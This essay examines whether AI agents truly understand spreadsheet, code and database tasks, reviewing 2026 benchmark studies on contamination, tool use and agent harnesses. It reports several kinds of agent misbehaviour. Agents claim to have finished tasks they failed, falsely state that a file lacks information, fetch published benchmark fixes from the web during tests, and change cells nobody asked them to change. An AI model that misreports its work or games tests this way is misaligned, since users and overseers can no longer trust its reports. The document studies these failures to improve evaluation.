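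On the quartile tasks, the control had a lift of only 5.6 points. After practice with the answer format on 20 other data sets, it reached 25.8, compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. Tabula-8B kept its lead on prices of shares and similar assets, but on the other 14 data sets the two were level, at about 6.5 points. This is the best evidence that the apparent skill with tables was largely familiarity with a format plus memory. It isn't conclusive, because the format examples came from tables. Llama 3's original training may also have included some of the data sets, since Silvestri and colleagues found signs of contamination on three of their tables in a Llama model of the same size.

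Tabula-8B is much smaller than the models people now use for office work, and predicting a label from a row is a different job from processing a table. A patient's age and blood pressure don't determine whether she has had a stroke, so even someone who understood the table perfectly would make mistakes. An agent that writes a query to find what Ben owes has to choose the right columns and conditions, but it never has to guess a value, because the answer follows from the rows. The study is good reason to distrust high scores on public prediction tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether a current agent can total a column.

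### Bug fixes that models could recite

Contamination is better documented for code, mostly for SWE-bench, long the standard test of models that repair software. It uses reports of real bugs from 12 public Python projects, whose original repairs were already available online. A model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its own repair passes tests it has not seen. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, is a selection of 500 tasks that engineers had checked.

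Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only a bug report and the project's name, and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53% on bugs from other popular projects. General knowledge of popular software may well explain much of the 53%, but it can't easily explain the gap, because the other projects were also famous, among them the mathematical library NumPy. When the models had to write functions that the researchers had deleted, up to 35% of their five-token sequences matched the original code on SWE-bench, compared with 18% on other tests.

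OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) contains more direct evidence. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the corrected rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code verbatim.

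Memory can help in subtler ways. One task's hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added such a setting around version 4.1. Remembering this would be useful in ordinary programming work, but in a test it gave the model information that it could not have worked out from the report.

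OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that required details missing from the description. Yet by September 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). A model with that score fails 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It could have guessed some of the missing details from a project's naming habits, but with so many flawed tasks passed, it probably remembered others from training.

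### What remains when the names change

None of this shows how much of the success is due to memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure it by disguising the code. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what that code did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug remained the same, but a model could no longer use names it remembered from the project to find its way around the code.

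| Model | Solved, original code | Solved, disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The models kept between three quarters and nine tenths of their success, even though the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. New names lowered success more than any other single change and made the tasks take more work. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, and produced the same repair both times.

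A human programmer would also struggle with `LedgerSuite`, which is misleading as well as unfamiliar. To check whether the disguise just made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 bugs that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, which suggests that the drop on the older tasks came from lost familiarity. But it solved only 19 bugs each time, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The model did much better on the older tasks, solving 46.8% of them. The newer bugs may be harder, but contamination may also account for part of that gap.

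File names are particularly useful clues. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026), an older model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, identified the right file for 62.3% of bugs when it saw the real paths and 42.0% when the paths were disguised. That difference overstates the effect of memory, because anyone would look for a time-zone bug in a file called `timezone.py`, even without having seen the code before.

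Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, kept the code unchanged and removed the tasks whose repairs a model had probably seen. To identify these tasks, they tested whether the model could complete rare lines from a project, and whether the repair was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. Removing them from SWE-bench Verified lowered a 2023 model's success rate by 42.5% of its original value, but a 2025 model's by only 5.2%. On bugs that would take a person one to four hours, the success rates of the ten best systems all fell by more than 20%.

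Even the 5.2% drop is partly due to a harder mix of tasks. The leading system had solved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%), and it solved 130 of the 174 that remained (74.7%), but a larger share of those 174 were hard. If it had solved each level of difficulty at its old rate, its score would still have fallen to about 76.3%, so difficulty rather than memory explains more than half of the drop. The result for the long tasks is more worrying, but it depends on only about 25 bugs.

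Having seen a repair doesn't guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues examined 30 bugs that the leading systems consistently failed to fix, although the repairs had probably been in their training data. In 16 of these cases, the systems looked for the bug in the wrong place, so remembering the repair would not have helped. Successful repairs also needn't be copies. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that, on another set of tasks from public projects, the solutions that passed had little text in common with the published ones.

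### Tasks whose answers nobody has published

The surest way to rule out memorisation is to use a task whose answer was not available when the model was trained. One common approach is to collect fresh tasks, as SWE-rebench does with recent bugs, but the next generation of models may train on them. Another is to write new tasks and keep them private. These stay useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust the graders. GDP.xlsx, a test of spreadsheet work, also relies on held-out tasks. The mathematical results of November 2026 did not need these precautions because nobody had a proof that could have leaked into the training data.

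OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and called for tests written by experienced developers.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of that kind. Engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to software they knew well, and they could not use bugs that already had a public fix. The researchers keep 76 tasks private. A typical request is about 150 words long, and the engineer's own solution typically adds or removes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit for incomplete work. On 80 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

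Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that current models find difficult, so the gap between these scores and the 97% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure memorisation. Nearly all the software is public, so the models may know the projects well. But they had never seen the changes, so they cannot have been reciting the solutions, and they still did most of what the graders checked for.

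A model can pass even a fresh test on a short table by using a shortcut, such as taking each customer's largest open order. It is much harder to see how a shortcut based on familiar wording could produce hundreds of lines of new code that work with the rest of a large program.

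## Whether the model or its tools did the work

An agent that writes hundreds of lines of code can run them, get an error message and try again until the tests pass. Structured tasks suit this kind of help because ordinary software can add up a column, pick rows out of a database or reject code that doesn't work. The more of a task the software does, the weaker the result is as evidence about the model.

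### One agent run on the orders table

Suppose the shop's owner keeps the five orders in a file called `orders.csv` and asks an agent how much each customer owes. The model requests the top of the file, and the harness returns the column names and the rows. The model then writes a short program that uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
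unpaid = orders[(orders["Paid"] == "no") & (orders["Cancelled"] == "no")]
print(unpaid.groupby("Customer")["Amount"].sum())
```

Python stops with the message `KeyError: 'Paid'`, which means that the table has no column of that name. The header in the file is actually "Paid" followed by a space, which is easy to miss. The model inserts a line after the second one to remove stray spaces from the column names:

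```python
orders.columns = orders.columns.str.strip()
```

The program now prints 25 for Ana and 60 for Ben. The model reports these debts and adds that Cy owes nothing.

| Step | From the model | From the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the file | The request to see it | The column names and rows |
| Write the program | The conditions for a debt, the grouping by customer | Nothing |
| Run it | Nothing | The error message |
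| Repair it | A guess at the cause, the extra line | Nothing |
| Run it again | Nothing | The selected rows and the sums |
| Report | The link between the output and the question, Cy's zero | Nothing |

Python did all the arithmetic, so these totals are no evidence that the model can add. The error message also helped a lot, but the model still had to work out that the column existed under a slightly different name. A worse model might have told the owner that the file had no payment data.

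If the model had left out the condition on cancelled orders, the program would have run without an error and printed 75 for Ben. Python detects code that it can't run, but it doesn't check whether the code calculates what the owner asked for.

### Guessing and checking

A sceptic can explain a run like this without assuming that the model understands debts. The model produces code that looks probable, the computer rejects what fails, and eventually a version passes. Someone can likewise open a three-digit lock by trying all 1,000 combinations, without knowing anything about its owner.

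The arithmetic supports the sceptic. If guesses are independent, each is right with probability p, and a perfect check picks out any right one, the chance that the system succeeds within n guesses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one guess in ten right, 22 guesses give about a 90% chance of success. A user who saw only the final answer would think the system very capable, even though most of the model's guesses were wrong.

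Trying guesses until one passes a check works only if each guess has a reasonable chance of being right. Suppose a program depends on six choices with ten plausible options each, and the model picks at random. It would be right once in a million tries on average, and would need about 2.3 million tries for a 90% chance of success. If an agent succeeds within a few attempts on such a task, its guesses must have been far better than random, and the checker can't be the reason.

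*AutoformBench* (2026), a test in which models write advanced mathematics for the proof checker Lean, shows how much the quality of the guesses matters. It reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of 341 tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136, with the same tools, budget and grader. A sceptic who replies that Opus is merely a better guesser still has to explain how it came to guess better at advanced mathematics.

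The assumption that attempts are independent is also a strong one. A model that counts cancelled orders as debts will probably do so again on the next try. If a model is right one time in ten because it always solves the same tenth of the tasks, 22 attempts will solve no more tasks than one.

Most checks in office work catch only some errors. Suppose one guess in ten is right, and the check accepts every right answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 guesses, it accepts 10 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so the first answer it accepts is right only about 36% of the time. Allowing more guesses doesn't raise that figure, because the agent stops at the first one that passes.

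Often nobody has supplied a check, and the model must decide what to check. A careful bookkeeper might compare Ben's total with his last invoice, but only if she suspected a problem. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested data-analysis agents that could run code, and found that in 57% of the failures it classified, the agent had committed early to a wrong interpretation, which running the code again doesn't reveal.

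### The same model with and without code

Genetics provides an early example of how much tools can add. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) connected OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. The prompt contained examples of web addresses that query the databases. Whenever the model wrote such an address followed by an arrow, a program paused the model, fetched the result and added it to the text before letting the model continue.

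GeneGPT averaged 0.83 on nine genomics tasks. Other systems averaged between 0.00 (GPT-2) and 0.44 (Microsoft's new Bing, which could search the web). The tools mattered most when the task was to match a DNA sequence to a place in the human genome or to a species. GeneGPT averaged 0.66 on these tasks by calling BLAST, a program that compares sequences, while no other system averaged more than 0.10. Jin and colleagues consider such tasks almost impossible for a language model without a program like BLAST.

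The databases deserve most of the credit for facts that nobody could work out by reasoning. But the model had to form the right queries, and it needed surprisingly little help. Given one worked example of looking up a gene's official name, it did about as well as with the full prompt on every task except sequence matching. However, the systems that scored 0.00 to 0.44 ran on other models, so comparing against them doesn't show how much the tools added to Codex.

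In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison using recent models. They generated a fictional company with 250 customer accounts, 2,500 deals and 3,000 support tickets, and wrote 27 questions about it. Every rule needed to answer a question appeared either in the question itself or in a company document. One question was what percentage of accounts in each size class had an urgent ticket still open. The researchers used two agent programs with access to the same company systems, but only one let the model run Python.

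| Model | Correct with code (of 27) | Correct without code (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 1 |

Each model made only one attempt per question, but the two strongest models' gains from the Python tool are far too large to be luck. Without code, a model had to read the records as text and keep count, which works poorly for 3,000 tickets. With code, it could write a script to do the counting. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same tool and gained nothing from it, so the tool was not enough by itself.

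Gruenbaum and colleagues then added eight questions that depended on a fact missing from the obvious record. In one, the agent had to find the discount the company owed a customer for poor service. The contract record showed 0%, but on a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, up to 15. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four different months, so the company owed 15%.

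Code no longer helped. Each model made 24 attempts with code and 24 without, three per question each way. GPT-6 Astra was right 13 times without code and 12 times with it, and Claude Fable 5.1 was right 18 times without code and 15 times with it. All the agents together were right once in 72 attempts at the two hardest questions, in which several records looked alike and none was marked as the right one. For example, a customer had received several renewal offers, but only one was still valid on the day the customer signed.

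The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on those two questions than on any other, and never declined to answer. They seem to have found a plausible record and stopped. A script can read every renewal offer in a moment, but the model has to identify a reason to compare them.

The value of a tool also depends on what the model can already do. *SleuthBench* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered questions about tables, either with Python alone or with Python plus a set of statistical tools. The extra tools raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 76.7%. They added 16.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 80% of the time with Python alone. Nearly all the gain came from questions about how much different columns contributed to a result. The tools made almost no difference on questions about data quality.

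Code doesn't make agents consistent either. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks that involved changing records in simulated products, such as booking a meeting room for a time when everyone was free. It graded the final state of the database, so a convincing explanation couldn't raise a model's score. Without code, the best model succeeded in 73.8% of its attempts, but no model succeeded in all three attempts on even 60% of the tasks. With code, no model reached 70% on that measure.

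### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in different spreadsheet harnesses

Code execution is only one part of a harness. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) compared whole harnesses on the kind of workbook a financial analyst builds. In one task, the agent receives a description of a fictional company for sale. It has to produce linked statements of profit, assets and cash, then calculate the ten-year return on buying the company.

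The tasks come from two financial modelling competitions and a professional training course. The reference solutions have about 58,000 cells on average, and the median solution contains 933 functions, compared with 10 in SpreadsheetBench, an older test of smaller edits. The researchers graded the tasks by difficulty. Level 2 tasks don't require deep knowledge of finance, while level 4 tasks are too hard for recent graduates without help from an experienced modeller.

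A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked each workbook for accuracy, formulas and format. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 92% of 408 cases. The rubric covers more than the final numbers because managers have to be able to follow a workbook and change its assumptions. In one case, an agent added up the wrong four quarters and still got the expected figure because the quarterly values were similar. The marking model detected this mistake, which a check of the answer alone would have missed.

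Yen and colleagues tested agents in three kinds of harness. Some worked through commercial products with a graphical interface, such as Claude Cowork and ChatGPT for Excel. Others worked in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, where the model can build a workbook by writing and running code. The rest worked in a harness the researchers built to compare models on equal terms.

The best score fell from 92.4 out of 100 on level 2 tasks (Claude Code) to 72.6 on level 4 tasks (Codex). Agents running Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better in the commercial harnesses than in the researchers' own. The leading models also differed clearly from one another in the commercial harnesses but not in the researchers' harness. Yen and colleagues conclude that the harness, more than the model's raw ability, is a main driver of performance on these tasks. They say they can't identify the exact cause because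 they can't see inside the commercial harnesses.

Some of the causes are in their own harness, which was very restrictive. It allowed 15 rounds of work and had 19 tools, none of which could run code. The tool for entering formulas filled one cell per call. Claude Opus 4.6 made 3,138 separate calls on one hard task, only 15% of the number of formulas in the reference solution. The models also saw only their last three rounds of work, so they sometimes rewrote cells they had already filled. A human analyst who had to dictate a workbook cell by cell would do badly too. These limits may also explain why the leading models scored alike, since they left a better model little room to score higher.

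The researchers' harness was good at preventing certain mistakes. It checked formulas and recalculated the workbook after every change, and none of the more than 1,850 finished attempts contained an error such as a division by zero. But on one of the easiest tasks, all four models that could use the harness properly made the same accounting mistake. They included a $100,000 increase in what customers owed but missed the decrease that offset it, so they got the second year's cash wrong. The harness's checks therefore caught only some kinds of mistake, and further attempts at this task would probably not have been independent of one another.

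Some agents in commercial products had a different problem. They did the calculations in another program and pasted the results, which were usually correct, into the workbook as plain numbers. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version pasted in whole columns this way. Those columns would not update if the client changed an assumption, so although the tool had done the arithmetic, the agent had not built the working model that the client wanted.

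MBABench 2.0, a newer version of the test, supports the same conclusion. A leaderboard on the page for Snorkel AI's *SnorkelFinance* shows that GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks when it ran in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The gap is only eight tasks and might shrink if someone ran the test again.

Liu and Han (2026) found much smaller effects in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which focuses on reruns. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. On a spreadsheet-editing test with one model, all six runs scored between 87.0% and 88.8%.

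*PLE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 85 tasks in physical engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47% and 51% in seven harnesses, and Qwen3 Coder between 4% and 6%. Gemini 4 Argon varied more, from 31% to 43%.

These results are probably compatible with MBABench. The harnesses that Liu and Han compared all let the model run commands and edit files freely, so none of them lacked anything essential. The researchers' harness in MBABench did lack something essential, and MBABench's tasks were also much larger than ordinary spreadsheet edits. A harness without the necessary tools can greatly limit a good model, but once it has them, further improvements seem to make less difference. In one exception, a model's success rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in a harness that did not let it continue answers cut off by the length limit.

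Liu and Han also removed the shell, the tool for running commands, from Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 still solved the same number of the 45 hard tasks, give or take one. This is hard to explain by guessing and checking, because a model that can't run code can't test its guesses. But contamination makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

Tools can also supply the answer. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Finding an existing repair would be sensible in a real job, but a test that allowed it would mostly measure the ability to search.

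### Judging the model alone or the whole system

When a model and its tools produce a result only in combination, we can test what happens if we change one of them, but we can't say what percentage each contributed. In the company test, GPT-6 Astra answered 8 questions correctly without code and 24 with it. Subtracting the model's score without code credits the code with 16 answers. But Python answers no questions on its own, so subtracting its score of zero credits the model with all 24. These shares add up to 40, although there were only 24 correct answers.

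One way to assign credit is to judge the model alone, which fits Mitchell's distinction between model and system and Bender's calculator remark. Python's correct sums are then not evidence against the parrot claim, and the shop's totals are evidence only of what the model supplied, which was the conditions for a debt, the repair and the report.

The Python tool did the arithmetic, which is a good reason to discount the sums but not the rest of the run. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V3.2 used the same tool on the same company's data, yet Astra got 24 answers right and DeepSeek got none, so the tool can't account for the difference. Astra had to write programs that fitted the records of a company no one had heard of before. Under the strong parrot hypothesis, familiar wording alone has to explain how Astra wrote them. The sandbox doesn't help with that explanation, because it just runs whatever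 code it receives.

A defender of the broader parrot description can still say that working code isn't evidence of meaning. In Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio describes the output as an illusion of craftsmanship that can nonetheless "function" as operational text. The computer runs the text whether or not any thought went into it. No performance by a model could count against this description, as with Bender's player piano.

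Even when we want to judge the model alone, whether to take away its tools depends on which ability we want to measure. GPT-6 Astra's 8 correct answers without code partly measure how well it can count thousands of records by reading them, which nobody needs it to do. Schools similarly forbid calculators when testing arithmetic but allow them in physics exams.

The other answer is to judge the whole system, as we usually judge people. An accountant works with paper, a calculator and a spreadsheet, and her clients still credit her with the accounts. Lin recommends that anyone describing what a language model can do specify the tools and software around it. This is the better approach for a shop deciding whether to buy an agent, because the owner will never use the model without its harness.

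But judging the whole system only partly settles the parrot claim. Mitchell accepts that a system that runs queries and uses the results is more than a parrot, but the model inside it could still be a poor guesser with a very good checker. The comparison with people is also weak because we assume that an accountant knows what her spreadsheet is for and would notice if it left out half the customers. We have to test an agent for this, and even the strongest models often fail on the questions with hidden facts.

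The shop's owner can judge the agent by how often its totals are right, and use the harness's log to see which parts came from the model. If Python did the sums, she has little reason to add them up again, and her time is better spent checking the line of code that determines which orders count as unpaid.

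## What AI agents get right and wrong in spreadsheets and office analysis

The shop's owner can check an agent's work on five orders by reading one line of code. Office workers more often take over somebody else's workbook, with a dozen tabs, unexplained colors and figures that may be out of date. Several research groups tested agents on files like these in 2026. In most of the tests, even the best agents failed more tasks than they passed, though much of what they produced was correct.

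Whether a failure supports the parrot claim depends on its cause. Suppose the owner keeps a note on a second tab that cancelled orders don't count, and the agent still reports that Ben owes 75. If it never opened the second tab, it searched carelessly. If it read the note and counted the cancelled order anyway, it probably didn't understand the note. If it added up the orders before reading the note and never corrected the total, it planned badly. The owner sees 75 in all three cases, but she can find out what happened by reading the log of the agent's steps, or by pasting the note into her request and asking again.

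### Seventy requests about unfamiliar workbooks

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests 20 model configurations on 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, including construction, insurance and healthcare. Each request comes with a complete file, and together the files hold 2.18 million filled cells. The agent has up to an hour to explore the file with Python and other tools, and then answers in text. Agents mainly have to find and interpret what a file already contains, whereas in MBABench they build financial models.

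The requests are typically about 55 words long, and 58 of the 70 don't mention a tab or sheet. In 41 tasks, the agent has to combine information from several tabs. In 21, some of the meaning lies in layout or formatting, such as a fill color that marks a record as invalid. In 14, the request contains a wrong figure or requires something the file can't supply, and the agent has to point out the problem.

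Each task has about 11 yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. In 39 tasks, the answer must include every item in a set and nothing else. Another AI agent grades each attempt and can open the file to check the answer.

Gemini 4 Argon passed the highest share of its attempts, at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. No other configuration exceeded 25%, and the median was 19.3%.

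An agent can do most of a task correctly and still fail it, so these pass rates don't mean that most of what the agents wrote was wrong. If the 11 criteria were independent, an agent that met each of them 92% of the time would pass only about 40% of its attempts. The 92% figure is not an estimate of Gemini's real accuracy, because criteria tend to fail together and even an empty answer would meet about a third of them, such as those that forbid a particular error.

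The professionals also started from workflows in which AI models had failed them, so the scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary requests. The publisher, Surge AI, sells data services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in tests that leave room for improvement. Still, the scores have risen quickly, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Three codes out of eight

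One of Surge AI's public tasks uses a clinical data dictionary, a file that lists the fields on a set of patient forms and their codes. The user wants the codes and values that identify patients who haven't left home in over four weeks, have arthritis, or both. The right answer includes eight codes for being housebound, two for arthritis, and a note that the baseline form has no arthritis field, which a colleague would want to know.

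GPT-6 Astra listed three of the housebound codes and both arthritis fields, all with the right values. The other five housebound codes were in the same dictionary. Against the seven criteria, its answer did as follows:

| The answer should give | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Only correct housebound codes | Met |
| All eight housebound codes | Failed (three given) |
| The right value for all eight | Failed |
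| The fact that the baseline form has no arthritis field | Failed |
| Only correct arthritis fields | Met |
| All the arthritis fields | Met |
| The value for both arthritis fields | Met |

The agent matched "have not left their home in over four weeks" to codes that do record this, and it included no wrong ones. That is hard to explain unless it had some grasp of the request, so the codes it missed are more likely due to careless searching than to a failure to understand. They include `B_HOUSB`, `W1_HOUSB` and `W3_HOUSB`, whose names abbreviate "housebound", a word not in the request. The agent may have missed them because it searched only for the user's own wording. A parrot would also depend too heavily on wording, but here one more search would have solved the problem.

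The omission could do harm, because a researcher who used only the three codes to count housebound patients might undercount them, and nothing would alert her to the mistake.

Muse Spark 1.3 made a similar mistake with a property company's rents. The user asked for tenancies with discounts about to end or with usable break clauses. The agent found all six tenancies with discounts but missed three, listed on a tab called BreakClauses, that qualified only because the tenant could leave early. This looks like poor planning, because the agent covered only the discounts and apparently never checked its finished table against the rest of the request.

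Another failure involves a workbook that tracks product certifications. Two products look equally ready on the main status sheet. But a pending certification is acceptable only if a particular party is handling it, and a separate tab shows that only one of the products is cleared. GPT-6 Astra recommended both and said the workbook did not list who was handling the pending certification.

The agent reported that the deciding fact was missing, so it evidently knew which fact it needed and had probably understood the rule. It failed to find the tab, but it also showed poor judgment by recommending both products without that fact. Better search would have hidden the poor judgment without fixing it. The false claim that the file lacks the information is also worse than leaving something out, because a user who believes it will probably email a colleague instead of opening the other tabs.

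The failure that looks most like parroting comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user asked for the number and location of the "DC auxiliary power cabinet" in an equipment register, and said the number should start with "+MDY". The agent named a cabinet that had the right prefix and was listed next to some auxiliary-power signals. The correct cabinet appears only in a diagram pasted into the first sheet. The agent relied on matching words, though a hurried engineer might have done the same.

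Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook. They think an explicit search step would address all four failures. This is plausible, but four examples are too few to tell how common each cause is, since the 20 configurations made as many as 7,000 attempts in total and most of them failed.

Careless search may be partly a failure to understand, since someone who knew why the researcher was counting patients would have kept looking. But how long an agent searches also depends on its instructions and training, and the instructions in this test included no advice about spreadsheets. If an agent gave the right answer after someone told it to list every tab first, it must already have understood enough to use what it found.

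### Building and repairing financial models

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 321 tasks based on real company accounts. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours preparing the tasks. The average task involves about 12 worksheets and requires changes to 594 cells. Except in the 24 chart tasks, an agent succeeds only if every cell in the finished workbook matches the experts' version.

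The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.89% overall and 12% on debugging. It was a leading model in early 2026, and current models would probably do better.

In the financial modelling tasks, Opus got an average of 89.69% of the required cells right but completed only 34% of the workbooks without an error. A single mistake can spread through a workbook because formulas use the results of other formulas. If the shop's spreadsheet shows 75 for Ben, it will also show 100 as the total owed instead of 85, and each customer's share of the total will be wrong. Correcting Ben's figure would fix all of these errors at once. The share of error-free workbooks therefore makes the work look worse than it is, but a high share of correct cells doesn't mean a workbook is ready to send to a client.

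In the debugging tasks, experts planted errors in a working spreadsheet model without telling the agent where. Opus restored 86.6% of the affected cells when a plus or minus sign was wrong, but only 18.4% when formulas produced error messages such as `#REF!`. These messages may not show where the fault is, because they usually appear in every cell that depends on the broken one, which may be on another sheet.

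Zhu and colleagues had Claude Code classify Opus's failures. The most common causes were inspecting too little before making changes, and making the right kind of change in the wrong cells. They also describe individual cases, which point in different directions:

- In a 13-sheet model of the company Monro, the agent correctly identified all three places where an amount was counted twice, but fixed only two. In the third, two lines of the balance sheet took their amounts from the same cells. The agent had lumped this error together with some doubtful cases and decided to leave them all alone. It had found and understood the problem, so the failure lay in deciding what to do about it.
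- In a banking model, the agent got 3 of 73 cells right. It used textbook formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but pointed them at rows that held other amounts in this workbook.
- In a model of Procter & Gamble, it needed the ratio of debt to equity. It copied the debt part of the formula from the ratio in the next row, which also included short-term loans, and got 0.459 instead of 0.227.
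- In a model of the software company Atlassian, the task was to correct font colors that showed which cells held typed-in numbers and which held formulas. The agent described the color scheme correctly, then mostly changed formulas that nobody had asked it to change. In one cell where only the color was wrong, it changed −0.3 to 0.3.

Of these cases, the banking model best supports the parrot description. The agent wrote formulas that are common in textbooks, and so presumably in its training data, but failed to connect the terms in them to the right numbers in the workbook. Bender and Koller's account of meaning is about this kind of connection. But the agent could have made the connection by reading the row labels, and it made hundreds of similar ones in other workbooks. The case shows that an agent can use a familiar formula without reading carefully, but it doesn't show that the agent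 is incapable of careful reading.

The Procter & Gamble error also looks like copying a nearby pattern, but accountants define the ratio differently, and many include short-term loans. The agent's real mistake was not checking which definition the workbook used. The Atlassian case is harder to explain away, because the agent stated the color scheme correctly and then lost track of what the user wanted.

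### Missing charts and misplaced formulas

In some spreadsheet tests, wrong numbers are not the main problem. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) used real workbooks, many from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They removed things people had added to the data, such as formulas, charts, colors that depend on a cell's value, and pivot tables, which group and total data. Agents then had to recreate what was missing.

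A language model wrote instructions at three levels of detail for each of 150 tasks. One example uses a sheet of people's ages, heights and weights. The first-level instructions give the formula for body mass index (BMI), the cells it belongs in and the data for a chart. The third-level instruction is "Create a scatter chart in Sheet1 using Age and BMI data". The sheet has no BMI column, so the agent has to realise that it must calculate one.

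The researchers examined 1,858 failed third-level runs, in which the agent earned less than half the available credit. In 62.3% of them, the requested item was effectively missing, and in another 26.2% it was in the wrong place. Only 11.6% had wrong values.

Some of the misplaced results were probably reasonable, because the short instructions often don't specify a location and the grader checked the cells the original author had used. An agent that put the BMI figures one column further to the right could lose credit even if they were all correct. But missing detail explains only some of the failures. Even with the fullest instructions, which specified exactly where everything belonged, Claude Opus 4.6 working in Python produced a perfect result in only 27% of its runs, compared with 18% with the shortest.

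Results also depended heavily on the design of the agent. Uniyal and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in their own agent program and in three existing ones. It produced perfect results on 20.0% of tasks in their program and on 12.7%, 12.0% and 3.3% in the others. The program with the lowest score let the model write code only once, without seeing what the code did, while the researchers' program showed it the state of the workbook after each step. If a model fails a task in one program but succeeds in another that lets it see its results, misunderstanding the request can't be the main reason for the failure.

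No model earned more than 10% of the available credit on pivot tables, even when it could use Excel's own programming language, which can create a pivot table with a single command.

The agents were also unreliable at reporting their failures. Claude models claimed to have finished the job in 80.7% of the runs that earned less than a tenth of the credit, and GPT models did so in 43.2%. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 drew a complicated chart and tried three times to confirm that it was correct. None of the checks succeeded, but the agent wrote that the chart's file "confirms all 4 series are present". The chart's bars overlapped, and its title was wrong.

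We would expect a parrot to make these false reports, because text about a task most often ends with a cheerful message that the work is complete. Training that rewards answers for looking finished could also produce them. Either way, the message is poor evidence that the result is usable.

### The right tables and the wrong calculation

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about where agents go wrong. Their Data Agent Benchmark, first released in March 2026, now has 104 questions about databases. They interviewed people at six companies building data agents, then used public data to reproduce the problems those people described. For example, the same book might be `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in another. An amount might appear as 1500000 in one row and "one million five hundred thousand dollars" in the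 next. A publication date might appear only in the middle of a sentence.

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. GPT-5 then classified a sample of the failures. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, the agent carried out a sound plan incorrectly in 57% of cases, made a bad plan in 31% and chose the wrong data in only 11%.

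Agents sometimes plan badly when asked for an average rating. Suppose one book has a single 5-star review and another has nine 3-star reviews. The average of all ten reviews is 3.2. Some agents instead averaged the books' averages, which would give 4. They may have misunderstood what the user wanted to know, though people often make the same mistake.

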